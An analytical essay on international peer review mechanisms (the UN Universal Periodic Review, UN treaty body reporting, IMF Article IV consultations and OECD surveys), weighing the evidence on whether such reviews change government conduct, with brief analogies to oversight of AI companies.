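Reviewers can raise almost any human rights question. They judge a state against the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the treaties it has joined and any voluntary pledges it has made (Lane 2026, *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK*).

The review is based on three reports, which are due at least five months beforehand. The government under review writes the first, and the UN human rights office prepares the other two. One compiles information from the findings of treaty bodies and other UN documents, and the other summarises submissions from campaigners, academics and national human rights institutions.

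The review is a three-and-a-half-hour dialogue in Geneva. The state under review usually sends a large delegation that includes a minister. Other governments take turns to ask questions, offer praise or criticism and make recommendations. Campaigners have no formal part in the dialogue, so they lobby diplomats beforehand, often at meetings held about a month earlier by UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that supports the review. The published report lists every recommendation with the name of the country that made it.

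The government then has a few months to decide which recommendations to accept and which only to note. UN records do not use the word "rejected", even when a government has plainly refused. The Council adopts the outcome at a public session, which UPR Info's *Policy Paper March 2026* (2026) calls a pivotal moment in the cycle. The government then has until its next review, about four and a half years after the last, to do what it promised. Publishing a progress report halfway through is optional, and the UN has no official procedure for checking progress between reviews.

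Governments made 57,966 recommendations in the 387 reviews of the first two cycles, or about 150 per review. In his foreword to Lane's book, Gianni Magazzeni, who ran the UN's work on the review from 2017 to 2023, puts the average at 280, from about 105 governments. If that many governments split a review's three and a half hours equally, each would have two minutes, and the state under review would have no time to speak.

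All 193 UN members took part in the first cycle. Israel missed its second review in January 2013 but attended a new one that October. The United States has since refused to take part in its own review. Lane and Storey (2026) argue that the review's universality has broken down.

### How much a review reveals

*State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (2019) covers the first cycle and the second up to 2014. In that period, states with worse human rights records received more recommendations, even after adjustments for region, economic size and the year of the review.

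The content of the recommendations is less revealing. Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, surveyed and interviewed diplomats who take part in the review, along with members of the UN treaty bodies. Only half of those who answered about the review thought it gave a largely or completely accurate picture of a state's performance. One interviewee doubted that people could tell whether Finland or China respected human rights more if the country names were removed from their reports.

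Reviewers often ask for very little, which is part of the problem. Of the 46,584 recommendations made up to May 2016, only 34 per cent called for a specific action. Carraro's interviewees said that governments avoid harsh criticism to protect their relations with the state under review. Park (2026) found in *Active Yet Cautious* that states of middling status were the most active reviewers but the least severe.

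Vague recommendations also make the next review less informative. UPR Info gives the example of a recommendation to continue "to improve national mechanisms for the promotion of human rights".

### How many recommendations governments carry out

UPR Info made the best-known attempts to count what governments did after their first reviews. About two and a half years after each review, roughly halfway to the next one, it asked governments, campaigners, national human rights institutions and UN agencies what had happened. It classed each recommendation as fully implemented, partially implemented (meaning only that the government had taken some action) or not implemented.

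| | 2012 count | 2014 count |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 66 | 165 |
| Recommendations UPR Info asked about | 6,542 | 20,452 |
| Recommendations on which it received comments | 3,294 | 11,527 |
| Fully implemented | 391 | 2,068 |
| Partially implemented | 859 | 3,428 |
| Not implemented | 1,884 | 5,602 |
| Too little information to judge | 160 | 429 |
| Share with some action, as UPR Info reported it | About 40% | 48% |

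UPR Info published the first count in *On the road to implementation* (2012) and the second in *Beyond promises* (2014). The increase from 40 to 48 per cent does not show that governments were improving, because both counts cover the first cycle and the second included about 100 more countries.

The headline figure of 48 per cent is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only 18 per cent of the recommendations in that count were fully implemented, and nobody commented on 44 per cent of those that UPR Info had asked about. The true share with some action lies between 27 per cent, if governments acted on none of the recommendations UPR Info could not assess, and 73 per cent, if they acted on all of them.

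The answers also depended on who replied. Governments tend to list everything they have done, while campaigners focus on what is missing. In 2014 UPR Info had more than 800 submissions from civil society groups but only 30 progress reports from governments, so it thought the true rate might be higher than its figures. For the United States, every comment came from campaigners.

Governments had acted on 55 per cent of the recommendations they accepted and 19 per cent of those they only noted. Accepting a recommendation in public might commit a government to it, which would explain the gap, but governments also accept what they already want to do. In May 2011, reviewers recommended that Sierra Leone ratify two conventions on child labour. It ratified both the following month, and had probably begun preparing before the review.

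The 19 per cent figure weakens the case for treating implementation as proof of influence. In 2009 China refused recommendations to reduce the number of crimes punishable by death, but in 2011 it cut the number from 68 to 55. UPR Info counted such cases as successes and suggested, as explanations, that governments refuse some recommendations as a precaution or that domestic campaigners take them up. But governments may also adopt a recommended reform for unrelated reasons. If they do so with recommendations they refused, they must also do so with some they accepted.

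In the 2012 count, governments acted most often on the recommendations that asked for the least, taking some action on more than half of them, and least often on those that asked for something specific. A government with undemanding reviewers can therefore achieve a high implementation rate while changing little.

Later research has not replaced these counts. In 2026 Lane still relied on first-cycle figures, comparing UPR Info's figures with a Universal Rights Group count that covered 74 countries. Carraro pointed out that UPR Info's studies do not account for other influences on governments.

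### The lottery study

In a working paper dated August 2025, Schmidt compared years with and without a review, using the lottery that the Council held on 21 September 2007. The first cycle had 12 sessions of 16 states each. The Council fixed how many states from each region would appear in a session and drew lots within each region. It kept the same order for the following cycles.

Some review dates were not random. A rule tied the reviews of 56 states to their terms as members of the Council. Switzerland and Colombia volunteered to go early, and the Council moved Haiti to the end of the cycle after its 2010 earthquake. Schmidt argues that the rule for the 56 members had nothing to do with their human rights conduct, because the Council adopted it after they had joined.

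The data cover every UN member in every year from 2008 to 2020. Each observation is one country in one year, or a "country-year", and about 470 of the roughly 2,270 were years in which the country had a review. The statistical model is, in words,

outcome = the country's usual level + the worldwide level that year + *τ* × *D* + other measured differences + chance.

*D* is 1 if the country had a review that year and 0 otherwise, so *τ* is the effect of being under review. The model removes each country's usual level, so the estimate does not depend on comparing, say, Norway with Chad.

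Schmidt first looked at how governments dealt with past abuses. An opposition amnesty frees political opponents or protects them from prosecution. A truth commission officially investigates past abuses. Schmidt counts a new trial when a government begins prosecuting its own officials for human rights abuses after a year without any such prosecutions.

| Share of country-years with | No review | Review |
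|---|---|---|
| An opposition amnesty | 2.43% | 4.44% |
| New trials of officials | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| A new truth commission | 1.55% | 0.21% |

Governments also became less likely to grant their own officials amnesties for human rights violations. But Schmidt found no detectable change in torture, political killings, citizens' ability to take part in politics or overall respect for human rights. Schmidt also found no sign that reviews made governments behave worse.

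The effects are proportionally large but involve few cases. Over 13 years, the differences in the table amount to roughly 9 more opposition amnesties, 22 more cases of a government starting to prosecute officials and 6 fewer truth commissions. Only one government created a truth commission in a review year, so a few different decisions would have changed that result noticeably.

To test whether chance could explain the results, Schmidt had a computer redraw the lottery 10,000 times and checked how often the fictitious dates produced differences as large as the real ones. All three results passed this test when the dates of the 56 Council members could vary. In a stricter version, those states kept their real dates and only the others changed. The result for opposition amnesties held, but those for trials and truth commissions weakened.

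### Why prisoners leave jail but torture continues

Schmidt's explanation is that governments do what makes them look good under review and avoid what might expose them to more criticism. Reviewers often ask about prisoners and prosecutions, but in the first two cycles they mentioned truth commissions only six times. A government therefore gained little credit for creating a commission, which could also uncover new evidence against it. This complicates the premise that review reveals breaches, because a review brings together what others already know but may also discourage a government from finding out more.

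A leader can sign an amnesty in a day, but ending torture requires control over police officers and prison guards who may hide what they do. Some abuses also result from poor training or overloaded courts. Schmidt therefore did not expect one review to reduce such abuses quickly, even where leaders wanted to stop them. But the lack of measurable change could also mean that leaders did not want to stop the abuse. Either way, the review had its clearest effects on decisions that demanded little of a government.

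All these effects appeared only in the year of the review, so governments may have changed only when they acted. For example, a government that planned to free some prisoners in 2013 might have released them in 2012 because its review fell in that year. Those prisoners would have gained from being freed a year early, but the review would not have affected the decision to grant an amnesty. If all 9 extra amnesties had been moved in this way, the rate in other years would have fallen by only about half a percentage point, which would be very hard to detect. Schmidt accepts that the evidence does not settle whether governments were putting on a show or making lasting changes.

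Israel's second review shows how closely a government can time a concession to its review. During the session, its delegation announced that a group of Palestinian prisoners would be freed that night, and several critical governments praised the decision while asking for more releases. But Israel also described the releases as a confidence-building measure with the Palestinians, and the United States had helped arrange an earlier one. The review may have influenced the timing or the announcement more than the release itself.

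Schmidt's other main example, Pakistan, fits the statistics less well. Reviewers repeatedly raised the impunity of officials at Pakistan's first review in 2008, and Pakistan began nine trials in 2010. The statistical effect appears only in review years, and Pakistan's next review wasn't until 2012.

The results also depended on how much power a country's courts had. Opposition amnesties became more common, and truth commissions rarer, mainly where judges did little to limit the government. New trials increased where courts had at least moderate power. The findings on amnesties and trials again weakened when Schmidt held the 56 members' dates fixed. If the pattern is real, the review produces its quickest concessions where leaders can act without consulting anyone, and those leaders may be able to reverse them just as easily.

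### Pressure and persuasion

The lottery can show that governments reacted to a review but not what they were reacting to. Most diplomats in Carraro's survey thought the review put considerable pressure on states, both from other governments and from the public. Participants in her 40 interviews, which also covered the treaty bodies, explained that recommendations come from named governments, so refusing one may mean disappointing an ally or a donor. One said that "it is so difficult to reject a recommendation" when a country's name is beside it. Diplomats also know they will face the same colleagues again at the next review.

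This supports the idea that officials care about their standing among foreign counterparts, but Carraro did not claim that participants' impressions matched actual compliance. Several participants said that nothing would change unless the government was willing. One cited North Korea as a success because it accepted more than 100 recommendations in its second review after accepting none in its first, though this shows only a change in how North Korea treated the review.

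In *Deliberative Capacity Building through International Organizations* (2018), Karolina Milewicz and Robert Goodin instead treat the review as a way of getting governments to discuss their conduct with other states and with campaigners at home. On this view, an organisation that cannot punish anyone may still influence governments by repeatedly making them explain themselves. Discussion could change what officials think they ought to do, whereas reputational enforcement requires only that they fear the consequences of a breach.

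Carraro's results offer little support for the part of this argument about the dialogue in Geneva. Most survey respondents thought that states learned from one another only to some extent or not at all, and no interviewee named learning as one of the review's achievements. There is more evidence of discussion at home. Schmidt found that Google searches about human rights rose in a country when it came under review. American diplomats reported that newspapers in Burma covered the country's 2011 review openly and at length, despite heavy censorship. Tonga's government consulted about 50 organisations before its first review, according to UPR Info.

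If governments came to accept new standards through discussion, their conduct should improve gradually and stay improved, whereas if they were responding to pressure, it should change when others are watching. The short-lived effects in Schmidt's study fit the pressure explanation better, although a comparison of one year with the next would probably miss a slow change in attitudes.

### What happens after the delegation goes home

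Lane studied that slower process in the United Kingdom, which was reviewed in 2008, 2012, 2017 and 2022. He searched government papers, parliamentary records and court judgments to see who used the review's recommendations. He argues that they affect law and practice when ministers, members of parliament or judges take them up. A recommendation has no legal force, but it can help a minister justify a reform or a parliamentary committee question the lack of one.

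Whether anyone does so depends on conditions inside the country. Lane lists knowledge of the review and belief in its value, the constitutional status of international law, the time and money available, and procedures for holding the government to account. Hostility towards international human rights bodies is an obstacle.

Britain is a useful case because its government supports the review abroad while human rights law is politically contentious at home. It helped design the review, has funded UPR Info and has paid into a UN fund that helps other countries carry out recommendations. It has also joined seven of the nine core UN human rights treaties. Yet it has not made those treaties part of domestic law in the way it did with the European Convention on Human Rights, so judges have less scope to use them. A government can therefore support the review strongly while giving its own citizens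 little help in enforcing the recommendations it accepts.

Lane's documents can show that a minister or judge cited a recommendation, but they can rarely show that it changed the decision. They are better evidence of obstacles. If nobody in government or parliament mentions a recommendation, ministers probably suffered little for ignoring it. In his foreword, Magazzeni calls the review the "least known, understood and utilized tool" of the Human Rights Council, even after four cycles. In the terms used earlier, the chance that a breach becomes public (*p*) may be high, but the chance that someone who matters reacts (*r*) stays low if few people at home have heard of the review.

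## Reporting to the UN human rights treaty bodies

Each of the nine core UN human rights treaties has a committee of independent experts, which reviews only the states that have joined that treaty. Those states nominate and elect the experts, who serve without pay for four-year terms. Creamer and Simmons (2020) report in *The Proof is in the Process* that by 2000 almost half of the experts elected had been government employees. Still, participants in Carraro's research considered the committees' recommendations more objective than those of diplomats in the Universal Periodic Review.

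### How a committee reviews a state

The cycle begins with the government's report on its laws and practice. Under the Convention against Torture, a state must submit one within a year of joining and then at least every four years. Argentina's 2002 report, for instance, broke down disciplinary investigations by province and outcome. Campaigners and national human rights institutions can send the committee "shadow reports" that add to or contradict the official account.

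The committee then sends the government a list of issues it wants to know about. Under a newer, simplified procedure, the committee sends this list first, and the government's answers count as its report. This saves officials work and gives the committee more control over which subjects the report covers.

Next, a delegation of officials usually travels to Geneva for two or three meetings of three hours each. One expert acts as rapporteur for the country and points out missing information, conflicts between national law and the treaty, and earlier recommendations the government has made no progress on. Other members also ask questions, and the officials answer on the spot or promise to reply in writing.

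The committee publishes its findings and recommendations as concluding observations, which most commentators do not consider legally binding. During the 1980s the committees could not issue them, because a Soviet-led group of members regarded judgments on individual countries as interference in their internal affairs.

Several committees also pick out a few urgent recommendations and ask the government to report on them before its next review. The committee on children's rights has stopped doing this because it lacks the resources. The Human Rights Committee, which oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, grades the response. An A means largely satisfactory, a B partly satisfactory and a C unsatisfactory. A government that does not reply gets a D, and one that rejects the recommendation or acts against it gets an E. The Universal Periodic Review has nothing comparable.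 An A shows that the government complied, but it might have done so without the committee's advice.

### Late and missing reports

Many governments report late or not at all. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, found that 25 of the 162 parties to the Convention against Torture had never submitted their first report by the end of 2017. Somalia's was 26 years overdue. Another 37 parties had at least one later report outstanding, though the committee had officially postponed some of those deadlines to manage its own workload. In all, 38 per cent of the parties were behind. The committee has begun to review states that never submitted a first report, so a government cannot always avoid review by not reporting.

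A missing report is weak evidence about a government's conduct. Wealthier states are more likely to report, but states with poor human rights records do not systematically avoid reporting. Autocracies often send reports that hide their failings, while democracies admit more. New democracies report less often than other states, but the reports they do send are unusually good.

The committees have fallen behind too. They received an average of 129 reports a year by 2017 and sometimes took more than a year to respond to one. In 2019, budget cuts meant that meetings might be cancelled. In 2025, several committees lost a session because the UN was short of cash.

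### Repeated reviews and torture

Creamer and Simmons tested whether reporting reduces abuse, using data on 154 parties to the Convention against Torture from 1988 to 2014. By 2014, 53 of them had completed at least three reviews. Creamer and Simmons measured conduct with Fariss's human rights scores, which adjust for monitoring becoming stricter over time. The scores cover killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention as well as torture. A score of 0 is the average for all countries and years, and each point is one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

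Since governments largely decide when to report, the researchers first estimated how likely each country was to undergo a review in each year. They based this on its wealth, population, political system, past human rights score, treaty commitments, earlier reviews and several other characteristics. They then gave more weight to countries whose history of reviews was unlikely, using in essence

weight = 1 / probability of the country's actual review history.

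If two countries had a review in the same year, and their estimated chances of having one were 0.8 and 0.2, their weights for that year alone would be 1.25 and 5. The second country counts four times as much because few countries like it had a review, so it also has to represent similar countries that didn't. With the weights applied, countries with and without reviews should be similar on the measured characteristics. The study used a scaled version of the weights to keep them from becoming extreme.

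One more review was associated with a score about 0.235 points higher two years later. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was removing authoritarian figures from the military and police leadership. The estimate for a single review, without the effect of a longer history, was 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero and, in some versions of the model, not distinguishable at all.

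Creamer and Simmons (2018) had already looked for a cumulative effect in the history of reporting under the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women. In *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights*, they found that self-reporting had a significant positive effect on women's rights.

Schmidt's lottery study, which found no detectable change in torture, does not contradict these findings, because it tested the timing of reviews and not their number. A single review did little under the torture convention either. The evidence for a cumulative effect therefore comes from a weaker research design. If the effect is real, it is also slow, since a state that always reports on time submits its third report about nine years after joining the convention. The most capable AI systems change within months.

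### Would these governments have improved anyway?

Weighting can balance only the factors that researchers have measured, so a government's private decision to reform its police could still explain why it both reports more often and tortures less.

Some evidence goes against this explanation. Countries that reported began with worse scores than those that never did, and later overtook them. New democracies, which one might expect to improve quickly, were especially unlikely to report. But Creamer and Simmons think new democracies delay reporting until they are ready for the political consequences of openness. If governments wait until they have progress to show, reports will coincide with improvement even when the review has no effect.

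*Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), an earlier article on the torture convention, found that reporting depends heavily on what neighbouring countries do, a government's institutional capacity and its commitment to human rights. The influence of neighbours is mildly reassuring because it has less to do with a government's own plans. Commitment is more troubling because it probably affects torture directly, and the 2019 study could adjust for it only through visible signs, such as how many human rights treaties a country had ratified.

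Creamer and Simmons also calculated how large a hidden difference between countries would undermine their result. If reviewed countries would have scored 0.1 points higher anyway, for reasons missing from the model, the effect of repeated reviews would no longer be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A hidden difference of this size is plausible, since Argentina's score changed by more than twice that in a single year. The number of reviews also partly reflects how long a country has belonged to the convention, and long-standing members may differ from recent ones. The result is a reason to take repeated review seriously, but it does not establish that reviews caused the improvement.

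### How reporting might reduce abuse

*The Proof is in the Process* proposes four ways in which reporting could improve conduct:

- **Elite socialisation.** Officials who deal with a committee repeatedly may come to accept its standards or want its approval.
- **Learning and capacity building.** Ministries learn what the treaty requires and how to collect the relevant data.
- **Domestic mobilisation.** Campaigners, journalists and legislators use the review to press for change.
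- **Law development.** Courts draw on the committees' interpretations of a treaty.

Creamer and Simmons show that the conditions for each of these exist, but they do not test whether any of the four caused the improvement. Some of the four also do not depend on reputation. A prison service that starts recording injuries in custody may discover and stop some abuse without fearing anyone's criticism. So even if reporting works, part of its benefit may not come from the harm exposure does to a state's reputation.

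A good deal of evidence suggests that state reporting mobilises local and international groups. For reviews between 2007 and 2014, the torture committee typically received more than five shadow reports for every state report. In all but two of those years, more came from local groups than from international ones. For example, Ecuador's 2009 report prompted a local foundation for victims of violence to describe ill-treatment in detention that did not fit the government's account. The committee included the discrepancy in its concluding observations in December 2010. States with worse records attracted more shadow reports overall, but local groups were reluctant to write them where torture was systematic.

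Shadow reports also depend on people who know what happened. Former prisoners, families and lawyers can describe abuse that a government leaves out of its own report. Fewer outsiders could say whether an AI company had skipped a promised test on a model it had not released.

Creamer and Simmons searched leading newspapers in 15 Latin American countries. Coverage rose in the year of a review and stayed somewhat higher the year after. Venezuelan papers had published almost nothing about the committee until 2014, when they ran 25 articles on the country's review. Brazil, Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia had much less coverage, largely because they had fewer reviews.

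Parliamentary records from Chile and Argentina show how a recommendation can become law and how long that can take. In May 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention. President Michelle Bachelet proposed a bill that September, saying she wanted to comply, but it never left the lower house. Ten left-wing deputies introduced another in 2014, again citing the committee, and it became law in 2016. By then the Senate had removed an article that would have ruled out amnesties, pardons and time limits on prosecution for torture. The committee had also pressed Chile over its amnesty law and statute of limitations, so its influence was weakest on the issues that posed the greatest risk to officials.

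In 2004, the committee recommended that Argentina create a national body to inspect prisons and investigate torture. Legislators did little until UN experts visited in 2012. One senator then urged colleagues to pass the bill creating the body quickly because the experts would be coming back.

Both cases are better evidence of influence than the cross-country association, because the people who changed the law cited the committee's advice or its experts' return as a reason. However, Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America because its relatively democratic institutions, active campaigners and partly free press made mobilisation plausible. They expect much less mobilisation in stable autocracies, where protest is dangerous.

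### Rulings on individual petitions

The committees can also rule on complaints from individuals if the state has agreed to this. Victims must normally have tried every remedy available in their own country first. The Human Rights Committee takes an average of four years to publish a decision, and its decisions are not legally binding. When it finds a violation, it asks the government to report within 180 days on what it has done in response.

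In the working paper *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, Schoner (2023) examined this procedure in 56 countries with poor records on torture, disappearances and unlawful killings. The data cover each country from when it accepted the procedure, 1969 at the earliest, to 2016. Victims had filed 984 petitions against 44 of the countries. The committee decided 412 complaints about physical abuse on their merits and found violations in 398.

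Respect for rights improved slightly in years when the committee found violations, but not in years when victims filed their petitions. This fits Schoner's argument that an accusation becomes more damaging when independent experts confirm it. The delay between petition and ruling also helps the research design, because a government cannot easily predict when a ruling will arrive. Schoner found no significant change after rulings of "no violation", but there were only 14, too few for a good comparison.

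The improvement appeared only where someone represented the victim, which was the case in 62 per cent of the rulings that found a violation. Schoner takes representation as a sign that an organisation could publicise the ruling. But lawyers may also choose stronger cases, and some work without a campaigning organisation. The finding also became statistically insignificant when Schoner accounted for other kinds of shaming as well as lasting differences between countries. Those tests used fewer years of data, so they may have missed a small effect, but the result is still fragile.

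Algeria shows that publicity may not be enough to make a government comply, even when it evidently minds the criticism. An association of families of the disappeared brought 15 petitions to the committee and promoted its rulings to the European Union, other UN bodies and the press. Its spokesperson told Schoner that the rulings made the government angry. Yet Al Jazeera reported in 2021 that Algeria had implemented none of the 44 decisions in cases against it.

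### When nobody at home takes up the findings

Jasper Krommendijk was more sceptical about concluding observations in a 2014 study of the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland. He found that most of the recommendations he examined had little effect. Those that did have an effect usually did so because campaigners, members of parliament or other domestic actors took them up. In all three countries a breach was likely to become public and critics could speak freely, so the weak point was the chance that anyone with influence would react.

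These countries may also have had less to gain from review than others. Creamer and Simmons suggest that people in established democracies may pay less attention to a UN report because they already have plenty of information about their governments. In a country that has recently left authoritarian rule, people might learn more from the same report, and it might give campaigners a rare chance to question officials.

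Krommendijk's conclusion is consistent with the Latin American evidence, since legislators and campaigners took up the recommendations there too. But it makes the committee's own contribution harder to judge. Chilean groups had raised the definition of torture with the committee before the committee advised the government to change it, so the recommendation partly repeated their own demand with the UN's authority behind it.

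## IMF consultations and OECD economic reviews

Unlike the UN committees, which work mainly from what governments and their critics send them, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) sends its own economists to collect figures and question officials. Article IV of its founding treaty requires members to give the IMF the information it needs to monitor their policies, to consult it when it asks, and to avoid manipulating exchange rates to gain an unfair competitive advantage. Members have no duty to follow the IMF's advice. The IMF completed 138 consultations and related checks in the year to April 2026, according to WAM's *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026).

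### From the staff visit to the published report

A consultation begins with a mission, in which a team of IMF economists visits the country, gathers data and discusses policy with the finance ministry and the central bank. The team usually issues a statement at the end. In the IMF's *Staff Concluding Statement of the 2026 Article IV Mission* (2026), on the United States, the staff called their findings preliminary and said the views were their own, not necessarily those of the Executive Board.

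The Board has 25 directors, who represent the member governments. The United States and China each have their own director, while most directors speak for a group of countries. The staff write a full report for the Board to discuss, and the director for the state under review can submit a written reply. The Managing Director then sums up the directors' views and sends the summary to the government, according to the notes to a release on China (IMF, 2026).

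A government that consents to publication can still ask for deletions, but the IMF's rules limit these to highly market-sensitive material and unannounced policy plans. Embarrassment alone is not a valid reason. These rules let officials speak openly about a weak bank without starting a panic, but they can also keep investors from learning the facts they most want to know. Reviewers of frontier AI would also have to decide what to withhold, because publishing a model's weaknesses could help people exploit them.

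The IMF does a little naming of its own. It publishes a list (2026) of members whose consultations are more than 18 months late.

### Economic surveys at the OECD

OECD staff also visit a country and draft a report, but governments have more control over the final text. The Economic and Development Review Committee, which includes every member government, discusses the draft with a delegation from the state under review. Officials from two other countries lead the questioning. The staff then revise the draft with the delegation, and the committee publishes it once all its members agree, including the reviewed state.

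A government can reply to an IMF report it dislikes but can't rewrite it, whereas it can bargain over the wording of an OECD review. Agreeing to the text may make the advice easier for a finance ministry to defend at home, but bargaining also gives the ministry a chance to soften the criticism. In a 2002 paper, Fabrizio Pagani, then at the OECD, described peer review as relatively non-adversarial and heavily dependent on trust between the states involved.

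In its *Going for Growth* reports, the OECD has calculated the share of its reform recommendations that governments acted on. Like the counts for the Universal Periodic Review, these figures cannot show what governments would have done without the advice.

### Measuring traction

The IMF calls the influence of its advice "traction". Mühleisen (2026), a former IMF official, writes in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice* that the term covers constructive dialogue, influence on policymaking and effective communication. Under this definition, advice can have some traction even if a government rejects it, as long as officials take the discussion seriously.

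The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which operates separately from the Fund's management, tried to measure how much governments act on advice about taxes, spending and debt. Staff reports often include a table showing what became of earlier recommendations. For *IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* (2025), the office used a large language model to classify these tables for 2008 to 2023. By this measure, governments had partly implemented about 61 per cent of recommendations and fully implemented 16 per cent.

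The evaluators also surveyed national officials, fewer than 60 per cent of whom said their government acted on the advice at least half the time. The evaluators treated this as a lower implementation rate, but it is a share of officials, not recommendations, so the two figures are not comparable.

Agreement with the IMF did not guarantee action. Of the officials surveyed, 73 per cent agreed with its advice on medium-term budgets fully or more than half the time, yet public debt kept rising. Some of the increase came with the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, so it does not prove that governments ignored the advice. But 85 per cent of the IMF's mission chiefs named politics as the main obstacle to carrying out the advice. Ninety per cent of the mission chiefs thought the advice took account of political and administrative limits, compared with less than half of the officials.

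These figures cover borrowers as well as countries that owe the IMF nothing. In *Assessing the Utility of, and Measuring Learning from, Canada's IMF Article IV Consultations*, Bessma Momani points out that a country may have to carry out the IMF's advice to get a loan or to receive the next payment on one. Its government may therefore comply because it needs the money. In a 2008 article, Domenico Lombardi and Ngaire Woods examined the politics of influence through surveillance, separately from the conditions the IMF attaches to loans. The clearest test of that influence is a rich country that doesn't need to borrow.

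An earlier evaluation, from 2013, suggested that such countries were hard for the IMF to influence. Officials in large advanced economies were the most indifferent to the IMF as an adviser, while those in Asia, Latin America and large emerging markets were the most sceptical.

The quality of advice also varied between country groups. In the 2025 evaluation's sample, nearly all reports on advanced economies at least partly discussed how budget policy fitted with other economic policies, such as interest rates, compared with about 70 per cent of reports on emerging and middle-income economies and around half of those on low-income countries. The IMF therefore gave some of its most thorough analysis to governments that already had many economists.

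The IMF has had trouble following advice itself. It reviews its surveillance every few years, and in the 2021 review it asked staff to pay more attention to economic sustainability, including inequality and climate change. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that staff had not done so consistently. The next review was still under way in May 2026, with traction as one of its three main objectives.

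### When the experts are wrong

In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office published a report on the Fund's surveillance from 2004 to 2007, the years before the financial crisis. It found that the staff had given few clear warnings and had often praised the American and British financial systems. The staff assumed that large advanced economies were unlikely to suffer a major crisis, and they tended to share the views on finance of the officials they were assessing. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, had warned in 2005 about growing financial risks, but his concerns had little influence on the Fund's country reviews.

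The evaluators also found that some staff felt unable to challenge the authorities of the largest members. Mühleisen writes that a 2014 report by the same office again described staff softening their reviews of large economies, and conformity helping their careers more than candour. The United States also has the most votes in the IMF, so the staff's access to officials did not guarantee that they would expose a problem.

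Governments also have reasons to doubt advice that IMF staff give confidently. In 2010 and 2011 the IMF shifted its emphasis from stimulating economies to cutting deficits, which the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Main Findings* describe as premature because growth was still weak and governments could borrow cheaply. The evaluators also found that a mission chief's educational background influenced whether the staff recommended a tighter budget, even after accounting for economic conditions. A government may therefore be right to ignore some recommendations, so a higher implementation rate is not always better.

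### Advice that Congress did not discuss

The IMF's 2011 review of the United States was much blunter than those before the crisis. IMF staff warned in the *Concluding Statement of the 2011 Article IV Mission* (2011) that the country's debt was on an unsustainable path. The full report appeared in July, while Congress and the White House were arguing over whether to raise the legal limit on federal borrowing before 2 August.

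Edwards and Senger (2013), in *Can the IMF influence U.S. policy?*, looked for signs that anyone had used the report in this argument. They read every congressional speech, bill and committee hearing from the period, along with White House speeches and press briefings. Both parties could have used the report. Conservatives could have cited its call to raise the retirement age and cut Social Security benefits, and liberals could have cited its support for worker training and for tax incentives to hire the long-term unemployed.

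Members of Congress referred to the IMF twice, and the White House did not mention its findings. Both members cited its criticism of the country's finances before making a different argument, one against a special budget committee and the other for a balanced-budget amendment to the Constitution. Edwards later blamed unclear messages for part of the problem and argued in *The IMF's Missed Opportunity* that the Fund should explain the costs and benefits of economic choices more simply.

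The study is good evidence that a public report can go almost unnoticed in the country it criticises. It is weaker evidence that the IMF had no influence, because officials at the Treasury or the Federal Reserve might have used its analysis without citing it. Still, tax and spending laws need votes in Congress, where hardly anyone seems to have cared about the IMF's views.

Fifteen years later the advice had changed little. IMF staff wrote in the *Staff Concluding Statement of the 2024 Article IV Mission* (2024) that the US deficit "is too large". Consultations are usually annual, but their next statement on the United States came 20 months later, in February 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *IMF sees steady US growth, calls for deficit reduction* that the staff expected deficits of 7 to 8 per cent of GDP in the coming years, more than twice Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's target.

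The administration did not reject the review. At a press briefing (2026), IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva said that Bessent valued "frank, candid, and even-handed surveillance". According to Lawder, she also said the administration agreed that the country's external deficit was too big. The IMF thought the best remedy was to cut the budget deficit, but the administration turned to new tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down its earlier ones.

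The federal deficit fell from 6.3 to 5.9 per cent of GDP in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended before the 2026 consultation (IMF, 2026). IMF staff expected "expansionary fiscal policy" to support growth in 2026 (*United States 2026 Article IV Consultation*, 2026). The government shared some of the IMF's aims but did not adopt its main recommendation.

### China's external surplus in 2025 and 2026

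China has the opposite imbalance, a current account surplus, which means that it earns more from trade, investment and transfers abroad than it pays out. The IMF (2026) initially estimated the surplus for 2025 at 3.3 per cent of GDP and attributed it to strong exports and a fall in the real exchange rate, which adjusts the value of a currency for differences in inflation. If prices rise 3 per cent abroad but stay flat in China, and the exchange rate does not change, Chinese goods become about 3 per cent cheaper relative to foreign ones. Chinese consumer prices did not rise on average in 2025.

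In December 2025, at the IMF's *2025 China Article IV Consultation Press Conference* (2025), Georgieva advised China to rely more on household spending and less on exports and investment. The shift was meant to raise prices, strengthen the real exchange rate and shrink the surplus. The Board repeated the advice in February and asked China to scale back "unwarranted industrial policy". The review attracted some critical publicity, including the Bloomberg Government headline *IMF Warns China's Economic Policies Are Causing Damage to Others* (2026).

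The staff also put a number on the problem. They estimated in the consultation report that the currency might be 12 to 21 per cent undervalued. Setser (2026), in *The Renminbi Appears to be Undervalued by 30 Percent*, explains how the IMF arrives at such figures. It works out a "norm", the surplus it would expect from a country's population, level of development and foreign assets, and compares this with the actual surplus. For China,

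undervaluation in per cent ≈ 7 × (actual surplus − norm),

with both surpluses in per cent of GDP. In its July 2026 report on external balances, the IMF used a surplus of 3.8 per cent for 2025 and a norm of 0.8, including an adjustment for the business cycle. The gap of 3 points implied an undervaluation of about 21 per cent.

The estimate of the 2025 surplus had risen from 3.3 to 3.8 per cent of GDP, which by itself would add 3.5 points to the undervaluation, so the higher undervaluation estimate does not show that China responded to the February review by making things worse. Because the IMF publishes its method, Setser, an outside critic, could use it to argue that the IMF was too lenient. He thinks China's official data understate its surplus, and that a better figure would put the undervaluation at about 30 per cent.

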